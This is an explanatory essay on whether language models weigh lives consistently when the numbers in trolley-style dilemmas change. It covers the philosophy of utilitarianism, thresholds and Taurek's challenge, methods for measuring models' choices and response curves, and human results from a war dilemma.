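# Do language models apply utilitarian calculus consistently when the numbers change?

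## The question and how it is put to a language model

A researcher asks a language model, the kind of program that writes the replies in ChatGPT or Claude, whether to sacrifice one person to save five. She then asks whether to sacrifice ten people to save fourteen. Both sacrifices leave four more people alive than doing nothing would, but the number of lives saved per death drops from five to 1.4.

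A strict utilitarian has to give the same answer in both cases, because only the net gain in value matters and it is the same in each. Suppose every life has the same value, v. Sacrificing one person to save five leaves 5v, while doing nothing leaves v, so the gain is 4v. Sacrificing ten to save fourteen leaves 14v instead of 10v, which is also a gain of 4v.

A language model may not answer this way. Models learn by predicting human writing, where sacrificing one person to save five is a famous puzzle that people discuss in standard ways, unlike sacrificing ten to save fourteen. Many of the people who wrote that text would also balk at ten deaths for a net gain of four lives. A model might have learned a threshold rule, which permits the harm only once the benefit is large enough, or it might give each additional life less weight as the total grows. It might also make mistakes with the numbers.

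### Utilitarianism and the trolley cases

Utilitarianism is the view that people should always promote overall well-being. Its classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, they held that an act is right only if the total good for everyone minus the total bad is greater than for any other act open to the agent. The entry splits the classic theory into eleven claims. The argument about 4v needs only a few of them, chiefly that rightness depends on consequences alone, that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to another, and that benefits can be added up. According to the online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism*, giving the same benefit to five people does five times as much good as giving it to one. It also describes a "scalar" version of the theory, popular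 among utilitarians today, which doesn't sharply divide right from wrong and holds instead that the more an act promotes well-being, the more reason there is to do it. This version also treats the opening pair alike, because the reason to act is equally strong in both.

Strictly speaking, utilitarians count well-being, not lives. Experimenters therefore keep the people in the story anonymous, so that the number of lives can stand in for the amount of well-being.

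A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming some people would save others. The best known is based on a case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), in which the driver of a runaway tram must steer onto either a track with five men on it or a track with one. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people would want the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed. Foot argued that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would injure someone in order to aid others, and Foot wrote that in such cases "the whole matter is open to dispute."

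Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander standing beside a switch. If he throws it he kills one person, and if he doesn't he lets five die, so a principle that killing one is worse than letting five die would forbid him to act. Thomson thought he may throw it anyway. This is the lever case that researchers now put to language models. In another of her cases, the agent stands on a footbridge next to a very large man, whose body would stop the trolley if the agent pushed him onto the track. Everybody she asked said that pushing him would be wrong. In her account, the bystander redirects an existing threat from more people to fewer by means that do not themselves violate anyone's rights, whereas pushing the man off the bridge is itself a violation of his rights.

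Philosophers who work on these cases mostly keep the numbers at five and one and change the story. To test whether a model applies utilitarian calculus consistently, we need to keep the story fixed and change the numbers. If a model pulls the lever to save five people but won't push the man to save five, we can't infer anything about its arithmetic, because it may be responding to the push.

### Benefit, cost, ratio and scale

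The benefit, b, is the number of people saved if the agent acts, and the cost, c, is the number lost. The benefit-cost ratio is b/c, and the net benefit is b − c. Scale is the total number of people at stake, b + c.

| Saved (b) | Lost (c) | Ratio (b/c) | Net benefit (b − c) | Scale (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 1.4 | 4 | 24 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 60 |

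A case has only two numbers, so any two of ratio, net benefit and scale fix the third. If the net benefit is n and the ratio is r, then the cost is c = n/(r − 1) and the benefit is b = rn/(r − 1). Holding n at 4 and lowering r from 5 to 1.4 therefore raises the cost from 1 to 10. If a model accepts the 5-for-1 case and rejects the 14-for-10 case, this pair alone doesn't show whether the lower ratio or the larger death toll led to the rejection. Adding a 20-for-4 case helps, since it has the ratio of the 5-for-1 case and the scale of the 14-for-10 case.

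Published designs cover this space unevenly. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) includes a lever prompt with five people on one track and four on the other, a ratio of 1.25 and a net benefit of 1. The text dilemmas in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) range from one life saved for every ten lost to ten saved for every one lost, with the characters otherwise kept neutral. Cases in which the sacrifice kills more people than it saves are easy to leave out, but they are important because without them a model that answers yes to every dilemma looks like a perfect utilitarian.

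### Getting an answer out of a model

The simplest method is forced choice, in which the researcher describes the case and tells the model to reply only with Yes or No, or with the letter of an option. The question can still be worded in many ways. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, worded each trolley case in four ways. The original prompt mentioned the problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and the variants swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", described the scene in full, or asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Asking whether an act is permissible differs from asking for advice. A utilitarian who thinks the lever must be pulled will agree that pulling it is permissible, but so will many non-utilitarians. A request for advice about killing someone may also trigger a model's safety training.

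Researchers can ask for ratings instead. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had people and two models rate how permissible an agent's action was and whether the agent intended the harm. A single rating can express degree, but it doesn't show where on the scale the model would start to act.

Free-text answers are closest to how people use chatbots, but the researcher then has to sort them. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argue that forcing a model to choose distorts its answer. They gave ten then-current models 62 political statements with multiple-choice options, and every model often failed to pick an option when not instructed to. If a model takes a side only when forced, they argue, that side is poor evidence of its values. This is a serious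 objection to drawing strong conclusions from how often a model says yes. Unless the pressure to choose works differently when more people die, the objection is weaker against a test that changes the numbers, because such a test compares two cases in the same format.

Each question needs more than one reply, because a model's output is partly random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token from those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.7 and No 0.3. At temperature 1, about 70 replies in 100 will be Yes. At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises Yes to about 84 percent. At temperature 0, every reply is Yes, just as it would be if the model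 had given Yes a probability of 1.

Most studies of moral choice sample replies repeatedly at temperature 1. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses a given action, and marginal action likelihood, the average of that probability over several wordings of the question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, follow that method with three question forms, two orders of the options and ten repeats, which gives 60 replies per scenario. Himmelreich took 100 replies for each combination of model and wording, enough to estimate a percentage to within about ten points. Himmelreich also warns that replies from one model are not independent in the way that answers from 100 different people are, and that the date of a test matters because a provider can change the software around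 a model without changing the model's name.

A method that takes less compute skips the sampling and uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" or "A" as its first token. But the first token may not belong to an answer. If a model nearly always begins "I'm sorry", with 2 percent of its probability left for Yes and 1 percent for No, a researcher who compares only those two would report a two-to-one preference for the sacrifice. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readings badly misrepresent what models trained to follow instructions go on to write, and raised particular concern about sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) recommends checking the written answer whenever the rate of mismatch between it and the first token is unknown. Both studies used older models, but this check takes little effort.

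Researchers also choose whether to use reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They can ask an ordinary model to think step by step, or use a model trained to deliberate. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) also varied the order, so that some prompts asked for reasons before the decision and others asked for them afterwards, when they could not have shaped it. Reasoning mode could matter a good deal for questions about numbers, since the model can write "14 − 10 = 4" before it answers. Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning off in their main runs to keep the models comparable and tested it separately.

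Studies also differ in how they handle refusals. Himmelreich sorts replies into Yes, No, Other (the model discusses the case without a clear answer) and refusal, and reports all four. Samway and colleagues retry until the model produces a valid decision, up to ten attempts. This choice can create or hide an effect of the numbers. Suppose that in 100 replies to the five-for-one case a model gives 63 yeses, 27 noes and 10 refusals, and that in the fourteen-for-ten case it gives 42 yeses, 18 noes and 40 refusals. Yes falls from 63 to 42 percent of all replies but stays at 70 percent of yes-or-no answers. Whether the ratio affects this model's moral judgments depends on what its refusals mean, and a refusal may be a reaction to the phrasing rather than a moral judgment. If a study drops refusals without reporting them, readers cannot check whether they changed the result.

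### From a verdict to a curve

Suppose a researcher gives an imaginary model a lever story in which acting always kills ten people, and asks it 100 times for each of five benefits whether to act. The model answers yes 3 times when acting saves 5 people, 20 times when it saves 10, 45 times when it saves 14, 70 times when it saves 20 and 92 times when it saves 50. Reporting only the majority answers would give three noes and two yeses, and would hide that the model is almost evenly split when acting saves 14. Plotting the percentage of yes answers against the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, or against the net benefit, gives a response curve, which shows how the probability that the model chooses to act changes as the trade-off improves.

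Such curves are often S-shaped. A standard formula is P(act) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where x is the ratio or the net benefit, m is the value of x at which the model acts half the time, and k measures sensitivity, which is the steepness of the curve. A flat line means that the numbers don't affect how often the model acts. Temperature changes k, as the 70-to-84 example implies, so the steepness of two curves is comparable only if both were measured at the same temperature.

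When the number of deaths is fixed at ten, the ratio and the net benefit rise together, so the curve cannot show which one the model's answers track. To find out, the researcher would have to ask about five for one. If the model answers yes about 92 times in 100, as it did for fifty for ten, its answers track the ratio, and if it answers yes about 45 times, as it did for fourteen for ten, they track the net benefit.

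### Consistent, utilitarian, right

A model is consistent if some stable rule fits its answers. A model that rejects every sacrifice is consistent, and so is one that accepts a sacrifice only when it saves at least three people for each one sacrificed. The second model would accept sacrificing one person to save five but reject sacrificing ten to save fourteen. A model is inconsistent if it accepts sacrificing ten people to save fourteen but not to save twenty, or if its answer changes when the options are swapped.

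A model is utilitarian if it accepts the sacrifice whenever b exceeds c and rejects it whenever c exceeds b, on the footbridge as well as at the lever. Agreeing to sacrifice one person to save five is weak evidence of this. A model might agree to pull the lever because it weighs lives, because it gives little weight to the rule against killing, or because it tends to favour action. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses a questionnaire that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. Changing the numbers also helps to tell these explanations apart, since it changes the consequences but not the rule or the action. Most utilitarians use their theory as a standard for judging acts, but recommend tested rules such as "do not kill" for everyday decisions. A utilitarian could therefore coherently want a chatbot to refuse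 the calculation.

Neither property makes a model's answers right. Philosophers disagree about the cases, and Thomson remarks in a footnote that John Taurek, who doubted that numbers should count at all, might tell even the tram driver to flip a coin. However consistently a model weighs the numbers, Thomson would consider it wrong to recommend pushing the man off the footbridge to save five, and a strict utilitarian would consider it wrong to decline.

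## What different moral rules predict when the numbers change

Suppose one person is on the side track. A strict utilitarian is indifferent about pulling the lever if one person is on the main track, and pulls it if there are two, five or five thousand. Her response curve is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 where b equals c (a ratio of 1:1).

Utilitarianism requires the sacrifice at 2/1 (two saved, one lost) as firmly as at 5,000/1. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), who revised a set of 46 dilemmas for psychologists in *Moral judgment reloaded*, wrote that a utilitarian response "should become easier as more people are saved." That may well be true of people who feel torn. But if a model chooses the sacrifice 60 percent of the time at 2/1 and 95 percent at 50/1, something other than utilitarianism has to explain the increase.

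### Seven rules and five cases

One possible explanation is noise. A noisy chooser usually picks the option she values more, but sometimes slips, and slips more often when the two options are close in value. If she values an option by how many people it leaves alive, her choices follow the S-shaped curve with its midpoint at a net benefit of zero:

P(act) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(b − c)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and k is again sensitivity. At k = 0 she chooses each option with probability 1/2, and as k grows her curve steepens towards the strict utilitarian's step. Cases with the same net benefit get the same probability.

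A noisy chooser might follow the ratio instead:

P(act) = b^k/(b^k + c^k)

Dividing the top and bottom by c^k gives (b/c)^k/((b/c)^k + 1), so cases with the same ratio b/c get the same probability, however many people are involved. When k = 1, the formula becomes b/(b + c), the share of the people at stake who would be saved by acting.

Compression is the tendency to give each further life less weight as the total grows, which psychologists have also reported in people. A simple formula for the value of n lives is n^a, with a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, a hundred lives are worth ten times as much as one life. Compression alone changes no verdicts, because n^a always rises with n, so b^a exceeds c^a exactly when b exceeds c. It matters once there is noise, because the gap between the options in the net-benefit formula is then b^a − c^a instead of b − c.

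The other rules need no noise. A threshold on the ratio permits the sacrifice only if b/c is at least t. A threshold on net benefit permits it only if b − c is at least d, and an absolute ban never permits it.

The table shows how often each chooser would act in five cases. The net-benefit chooser has k = 0.5, the ratio chooser has k = 1, the compressing chooser has a = 0.5 and k = 1, and both thresholds are 3.

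| Rule | 2/1 | 5/1 | 14/10 | 50/10 | 104/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net benefit, with noise | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Ratio, with noise | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Compression, with noise | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Ratio of at least 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Net benefit of at least 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

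For 14/10, the net benefit is 4, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 4)), or 0.88. The ratio chooser's probability is 14/24, or 0.58. For the compressing chooser, the square roots of 14 and 10 are 3.74 and 3.16, and the gap of 0.58 between them gives a probability of 0.64.

The settings are illustrative, and a different k would change most of the decimals. The useful predictions are which cells in a row are equal and which are larger, because many of these hold under any settings.

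### Which pairs of cases separate the rules

The cases 5/1, 14/10 and 104/100 all have a net benefit of 4. Any rule that depends only on net benefit treats them alike, so if a model acts much less often at 104/100 than at 5/1, that is evidence against all such rules. The compressing chooser's probability also falls, from 0.77 to 0.55, so the drop doesn't show that the model follows the ratio.

To distinguish the ratio rule from the compression rule, the researcher can compare 5/1 with 50/10. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so the ratio chooser acts 83 percent of the time in each, while the compressing chooser goes from 77 to 98 percent. The net-benefit chooser also acts more often, but it rises only from 88 to nearly 100 percent because it started close to the maximum. With k = 0.05, it would have gone from 55 to 88 percent. If a model answers yes to almost everything, the difference between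 these rules can be hidden, so the test must include some cases where its answers are mixed.

The most informative pair is probably 2/1 and 14/10, because the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4 while the net benefit rises from 1 to 4. For any k above zero, the ratio chooser is more willing to act at 2/1, while the net-benefit chooser is more willing to act at 14/10.

The compressing chooser's behavior depends on *a*. It is equally ready to act at 2/1 and 14/10 when 2^*a* − 1 equals 14^*a* − 10^*a*, which happens when *a* is about 0.34. Above that value it is readier at 14/10, like the net-benefit chooser, and below it is readier at 2/1. The same calculation for 2/1 and 104/100 gives a switch at about 0.67. So if a model is a noisy compressing chooser and acts most often at 14/10, less often at 2/1 and least often at 104/100, its *a* is between about 0.34 and 0.67.

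The ratio rule is an extreme form of compression. Suppose a chooser values n lives at ln n, the natural logarithm, which grows even more slowly than a square root. The gap in value between acting and not acting is then ln b − ln c, which equals ln(b/c). Putting this gap into the noisy formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−k ln(b/c))). Since exp(−k ln(b/c)) equals (c/b)^k, the result is b^k/(b^k + c^k), which is the ratio rule. Setting a = 1 gives the net-benefit rule, and as a shrinks towards zero (with k scaled up to match), the choices approach the ratio rule. A researcher who fits a logarithmic utility curve to a model's choices is therefore in effect claiming that the model follows the ratio rule.

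An experiment that always sacrifices one person can't separate the effect of the ratio (b) from that of the net benefit (b − 1), because the two rise together. For 2/1, 5/1 and 50/1, the ratio chooser acts 67, 83 and 98 percent of the time, and the net-benefit chooser 62, 88 and 100 percent. More data wouldn't help much, because any curve that depends on b can be plotted against either quantity, and only an assumption about the curve's shape would favour one over the other. Every dilemma that Christensen and colleagues kept involves killing one person to save anywhere from five people to thousands. Their set can show that people become more willing to act when more lives are saved, but not whether the ratio or the net benefit is responsible.

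Telling noise from a threshold requires the curve's midpoint as well as its slope. Suppose a chooser requires a ratio of 3 but applies this threshold noisily, so that P(act) = b^k/(b^k + (3c)^k). Her curve is as smooth as the ordinary ratio chooser's, but it passes one half at a ratio of 3 instead of 1. In the net-benefit and ratio formulas, noise makes a utilitarian err in both directions around 1:1 but does not move the midpoint. Finding the midpoint requires some cases with ratios below 1:1, such as 1:5, where the ratio chooser still acts 17 percent of the time.

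The grid also cannot distinguish an absolute ban on killing from a rule that permits killing only for a net benefit of at least a million lives. Both rules give the same five zeros, and only much larger numbers would separate them.

### Why a utilitarian's answers might be graded

Apart from noise, a utilitarian's choices might reflect doubt about the facts of the story. Suppose she believes that pulling the lever will certainly kill the c people on the side track but will save the b people on the main track only with probability p. She expects to save pb people, so she acts if pb exceeds c, or equivalently if b/c exceeds 1/p. If she thinks the rescue has an even chance of working, she needs a ratio above 2. She will accept 5/1, where she expects to save 2.5 people and kill one, and reject 14/10, where she expects to save seven and kill ten. This pattern looks like a departure from utilitarianism,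 but it maximises the expected number of survivors given her beliefs.

If her confidence p also varies from one reading of the story to the next, her answers form a smooth curve. Suppose p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. She then acts with probability 1 − c/b, which is 0.50 at 2/1, 0.80 at 5/1 and 50/10, 0.29 at 14/10 and 0.04 at 104/100. Her answers depend only on the ratio, even though she cares only about the expected number of lives.

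In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues give a formula for cases where both the rescue and the killing are uncertain. Their expected ratio is the number of people who might be saved times the probability of saving them, divided by the number who might be killed times the probability of killing them. They also cite evidence that people who are told an outcome is certain often substitute a lower estimate of their own. A language model might do the same, having learned from what people write. Telling it that the lever works may therefore not be enough, and it would make sense to ask it to estimate the probability that the rescue will succeed.

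The chooser might also doubt utilitarianism itself. Suppose she is 80 percent confident in it and gives the other 20 percent to a view that counts each killing as being as bad as losing eight lives, whatever good it does. If she weighs the views by her confidence in them, the value of acting is 0.8(b − c) − 0.2 × 8c, so she acts only if the ratio of b to c exceeds 3. If the rival view instead treated a killing as one fixed wrong, however many people died, the threshold would be on net benefit, b − c. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare wrongs across theories like this, and if the rival view bans killing absolutely, it is hard to see what finite number could replace the eight.

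She might instead pick a theory at random each time, choosing utilitarianism 80 percent of the time and an absolute ban the rest. She would then act 80 percent of the time at 2/1, at 104/100 and at every other case in the grid. Doubt about moral theory produces a slope only if she weighs the theories against each other and something else, such as her confidence, also varies. If nothing else varies, weighing them produces another step.

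When giving ratings rather than making choices, a scalar utilitarian can properly recommend 50/10 more strongly than 5/1. But her ratings should follow the net benefit, so 5/1 and 104/100 should get the same rating because both have a net benefit of 4.

### Should the numbers count at all?

Every rule above except the ban assumes that lives can be added up. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied this. In his main example, taken from Foot, someone has a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance of surviving, even if the choice were between one person and fifty.

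His case involves rescue rather than sacrifice, because nobody takes anything that belongs to David. But the argument also applies to the trolley cases, because if five deaths are no worse than one, there is no greater harm to weigh against the wrong of killing.

In one argument, Taurek assumes that if the drug belonged to David, David could take it himself without wronging anyone. He thinks a third party with no special obligations may adopt David's point of view, so whatever is permissible for David is permissible for her, and nobody has to save the five. He also appeals to the common view that the drug's owner may give it to a friend instead of five strangers. He argues that if she had an obligation to save the five, she couldn't escape it merely because she likes someone else more.

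Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission to save himself is agent-relative, meaning that it does not give other people permission to save him. If such permissions did extend to everyone, and someone may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, then a bystander who could save either the arm or the life, without losing anything herself, may also choose the arm. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but Parfit could think of nobody else who did. Most readers will probably find it much harder to believe than the claim that five lives matter more than one.

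Taurek's deeper argument is that when five people die, none of them loses more than David would, and no one suffers all five losses. He would save five valuable objects over one because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what it means to that person, so he wants to ask "worse for whom?" when considering whether five deaths would be worse than David's.

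Parfit answers that a sum of suffering isn't mysterious. Someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one, although he never feels all fifty at once. If fifty headaches in one life add up without being felt together, fifty headaches in fifty lives should too. Taurek might only mean that suffering in different lives doesn't add up morally, so that a million people in pain is no worse than one person in the same pain. That view is coherent, and Parfit shows how little else supports it rather than refuting it. He also rejects the claim that counting lives fails to respect people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

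The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes another problem with Taurek's conclusion that five deaths are no worse than one. If he is right, there is no reason to turn the trolley away from the five, and no reason not to turn it towards them if it is heading for the one worker. For this reason, according to the entry, few deontologists (people who hold that some acts are wrong regardless of their effects) rely on his conclusion. When the choice is only about whom to save, many would save the larger group, while others would toss a coin or a weighted coin.

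If the weighted coin gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, it saves the larger group with probability b/(b + c), which is the ratio rule with k = 1. With k = 0 the same rule gives Taurek's fair coin, and as k grows without limit it approaches the strict utilitarian's step. So in a rescue case, a model that chooses the larger group 83 percent of the time at 5/1 and 58 percent of the time at 14/10 might be noisy, or it might in effect be running a weighted lottery. We can't tell which from the percentages, although the model's written reasons might give a hint.

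*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position in between. It argues that numbers count, but that it may be right to toss a coin when the groups are nearly equal in size, as with 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because fairness to each person can then outweigh the value of saving one more. Parfit grants that there is always some reason to toss a coin, since it gives everyone a chance, but thinks the extra lives outweigh that reason when the choice is between David and the five. If 104/100 counts as nearly equal, someone who holds the in-between view would answer yes to 5/1 and split evenly at 104/100, without any arithmetical error or compression.

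### Thresholds on killing

An absolute ban on killing is the simplest alternative to utilitarianism. It explains why most people condemn a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, and it protects the patient no matter how many people need organs. A well-known objection is that it also forbids killing one person to save a city.

An absolute ban on killing is also hard to apply to risk. Many critics argue that theories with absolute prohibitions can't deal satisfactorily with acts that only might violate them, though Lee-Stronach defends such theories in *Morality, Uncertainty*. If any chance of killing someone ruled out an act, nobody would be allowed to drive an ambulance. If the ban covered only acts that were certain to kill, a small doubt about whether the sacrifice would be fatal would lift it. Even someone who gives no weight to the numbers could therefore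 judge a story in which the worker "will probably die" differently from one in which he will die.

Threshold deontology holds that people have rights that normally override good consequences, but not when enough is at stake. Philosophers who defend the view usually set the threshold very high. Nelkin and colleagues cite Robert Nozick's phrase "catastrophic moral horror" and Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency", but point out that the theory doesn't require a high threshold. Someone who thinks it permissible to kill one person to save five but not to save two is neither a utilitarian nor an absolutist, and a threshold between those ratios would explain her answers.

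They also ask whether the threshold should be on the ratio or the difference, which they have not seen any threshold deontologist address. The standard example of killing one person to save a city doesn't help, because it sacrifices only one person, the same flaw as in the one-person experiments. They tentatively argue for the ratio, because killing 100 people to save 200 seems equivalent to a hundred separate trades of one life for two, so the large trade should get the same answer as each small one.

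The argument has some force against anyone who accepts killing 100 people to save 200 only because a hundred extra lives sounds like a lot. But it fits badly with the idea that catastrophes are special. If it is wrong to kill one person to save two, the argument implies that it is wrong to kill a hundred million to save two hundred million, even though two hundred million deaths would clearly be a catastrophe. A threshold deontologist who wants to avoid catastrophes therefore has reason to base the threshold on an amount, and to deny that the large trade is just many small ones.

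A common objection to thresholds of either kind is that they are arbitrary. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are ad hoc additions, foreign to the theory they are meant to save from counterexamples. If the threshold is a net benefit of 1,000 lives, killing one person to save 1,000 is forbidden, but killing one to save 1,001 is permitted. It is hard to see why adding one more person should cancel someone's right to life when adding each of the others did not.

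One reply is that the boundary may be real but vague, like the boundary of baldness. Another is that the threshold can follow from the weights a person gives to different considerations, rather than being stipulated separately. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, studied a war dilemma in which bombing civilians would save soldiers' lives. They note that anyone who gives fixed weights to both groups will have a ratio threshold. If the weight on each civilian spared is α and the weight on each soldier saved is 1 − α, sacrificing c civilians to save b soldiers is right when (1 − α)b exceeds αc, or equivalently when b/c exceeds α/(1 − α). With α = 0.75, the threshold is 3, which is just the exchange rate between not harming civilians and saving soldiers. A critic can still ask why the weight is 0.75,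 but she can ask the same about any view on which more than one thing matters.

A kind of consequentialism can produce the same threshold. Suppose the chooser wants the best outcome but thinks a death by killing is three times as bad as a death by accident. She will kill one person to prevent accidental deaths only if there are more than three of them. Nelkin and colleagues call this theory rights consequentialism and show how to test for it. If a murderer is about to kill the people in danger, the deaths on both sides are killings and equally bad, so the chooser should be willing to kill one person to save two. If a model requires a ratio of 3 to 1 when a trolley threatens the group but accepts 2 to 1 when a terrorist does, it may be minimising killings. A threshold deontologist would normally require the higher ratio in both cases.

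### When small harms don't add up

Everyone in the prediction grid stands to lose the same thing. Many people who count lives when the harms are equal would not let one person die to spare a million people a headache. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) defines limited aggregation as the view that we should sometimes satisfy the largest total of competing moral claims, depending on how strong the claims are. On views of this kind, lives can be added up and weighed against other lives, but headaches are too minor to outweigh a life, however many there are.

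Parfit considered an early form of this idea while replying to Taurek, who thought that if many small harms can't outweigh a large one, this must be because harms to different people don't add up at all. Parfit's alternative explanation was that perhaps we should save the one person because he would otherwise be the worst off. But if we have to choose between saving one person with arthritis from going blind and saving many blind people from getting arthritis, anyone we don't help ends up with both conditions. The one person would then be no worse off than the others would be, and it seems much less clear that we should save him no matter how many others there are.

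We also can't say that one day of agony is a worse outcome than any number of days of minor pain. Within a single life, a thousand days of minor pain could be worse than one day of agony, and it would be odd if this stopped being true when the days belonged to different people. Parfit suggests that those who still want to help the one person in agony should stop being consequentialists about such cases. They can say that his claim is more urgent even though the many days of minor pain are the worse outcome. This lets them deny that many people's headaches can outweigh one person's agony without agreeing with Taurek about lives.

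When every harm in a rescue is a death, limited aggregation predicts the same answers as counting lives. It differs from utilitarianism only when the two groups face different harms. A utilitarian who thinks a death is as bad as a million headaches will let one person die to prevent a million and one headaches. Someone who accepts limited aggregation will save the person however many headaches the researcher adds, so her response curve stays at zero. An experiment that mixes deaths with lesser injuries and plots all the answers against the ratio could therefore make a stable rule look erratic.

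### Transitivity and GARP

Each rule so far determines what to do in a single case. To check whether a chooser's answers are consistent with each other, we need a test that doesn't assume any particular rule. The most familiar is transitivity, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A footnote in Taurek's article contains an awkward example, which he credits to Robert Schwartz. There are three people, Ann, Bob and Cat, and three options:

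- save Ann
- save Ann and Bob
- save Cat

Someone who follows Taurek tosses a coin to choose between saving Ann and saving Cat. She also tosses a coin to choose between saving Cat and saving both Ann and Bob, because in her view the numbers don't count. If tossing a coin means that the options are equally good, then saving Ann is as good as saving Cat, and saving Cat is as good as saving Ann and Bob. Transitivity then implies that saving Ann alone is as good as saving Ann and Bob. But saving both is better, since it also helps Bob and makes nobody worse off.

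Taurek wrote that Schwartz had found a way to handle such cases that appeared compatible with Taurek's view, but he didn't include it. Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that the view does lead to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it. A defender could reply that tossing a coin shows respect for the people involved and doesn't rank the outcomes as equal. Limited aggregation faces a similar difficulty. Enough lost legs might outweigh one death, and enough broken fingers might outweigh those lost legs, even if no number of broken fingers could outweigh the death. Intransitive choices therefore suggest a problem, but they can result from carefully following a moral rule.

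The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) applies the same idea to people's actual choices. Choosing an option shows that the chooser ranks it at least as high as every other available option, and a chain of choices can reveal rankings between options she never compared directly. Guzmán and colleagues describe a violation as revealing that x is more right than y and also that y is at least as right as x. Someone who always picks the option that scores highest on a well-behaved scale of rightness will never violate GARP.

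In the example of Ann, Bob and Cat, suppose the first coin favours Ann over Cat and the second favours Cat over Ann and Bob. The choices then reveal that saving Ann is at least as right as saving Cat, which is at least as right as saving Ann and Bob. But when the chooser later decides between saving Ann alone and saving Ann and Bob, she saves both, which must be strictly better because it also saves Bob. This contradicts the earlier ranking, so her choices violate GARP. With fair coins, this happens a quarter of the time.

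The same test works on sacrificial dilemmas. Suppose a model agrees to sacrifice one person to save two, but refuses to sacrifice that person to save those two and three others. Its answers imply that saving the two is at least as right as sparing the one, and that sparing the one is at least as right as saving all five. If it also ranks saving all five above saving only two of them when no sacrifice is involved, no scale of rightness can explain all three answers.

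A chooser can pass the test without being a utilitarian. In the war dilemma, someone who always spares the civilians satisfies GARP, because her choices match those of someone who gives soldiers' lives zero weight. Someone who always sacrifices the civilians also satisfies it, as does someone who weighs both groups and switches at a ratio of 3.

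## How people respond when the numbers change

Researchers often call language models' inconsistencies human-like. To judge that description, we need to know how people themselves respond when the numbers change.

### A war with 21 trade-offs

The most detailed evidence comes from a war dilemma that Guzmán and colleagues gave to 1,745 American adults. Country A is certain to win its war against country B and has to decide how to end it. In the introductory version, conventional fighting kills 6 million soldiers, all conscripts, and almost no civilians. If A bombs B and kills 4 million civilians, B surrenders at once and almost no soldiers die. A can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants said which outcome they felt was morally right.

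The experiment had 21 scenarios. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the number of civilians who had to die to save them all ranged from 1 to 6 million. Each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Killing all of these civilians always led to the fewest deaths, so a strict utilitarian would choose it every time. Everyone answered the full set twice, once with unwilling soldiers and civilians, and once where either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

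Only 367 people, about a fifth, gave the same extreme answer every time in both rounds. Seventy-one percent chose a compromise at least once, killing some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers. The share of soldiers that people wanted to save rose with the number of soldiers per civilian (S/C), but it stayed about the same when the number of soldiers (S) changed and S/C didn't. For example, two scenarios had two soldiers per civilian, one with 4 million soldiers at risk and the other with 6 million. Sacrificing all the civilians would save a net 2 million lives in the first and 3 million in the second, but people's answers differed little. Six scenarios allowed only the two extremes, as in a trolley problem, and more people chose to sacrifice the civilians in those as S/C rose.

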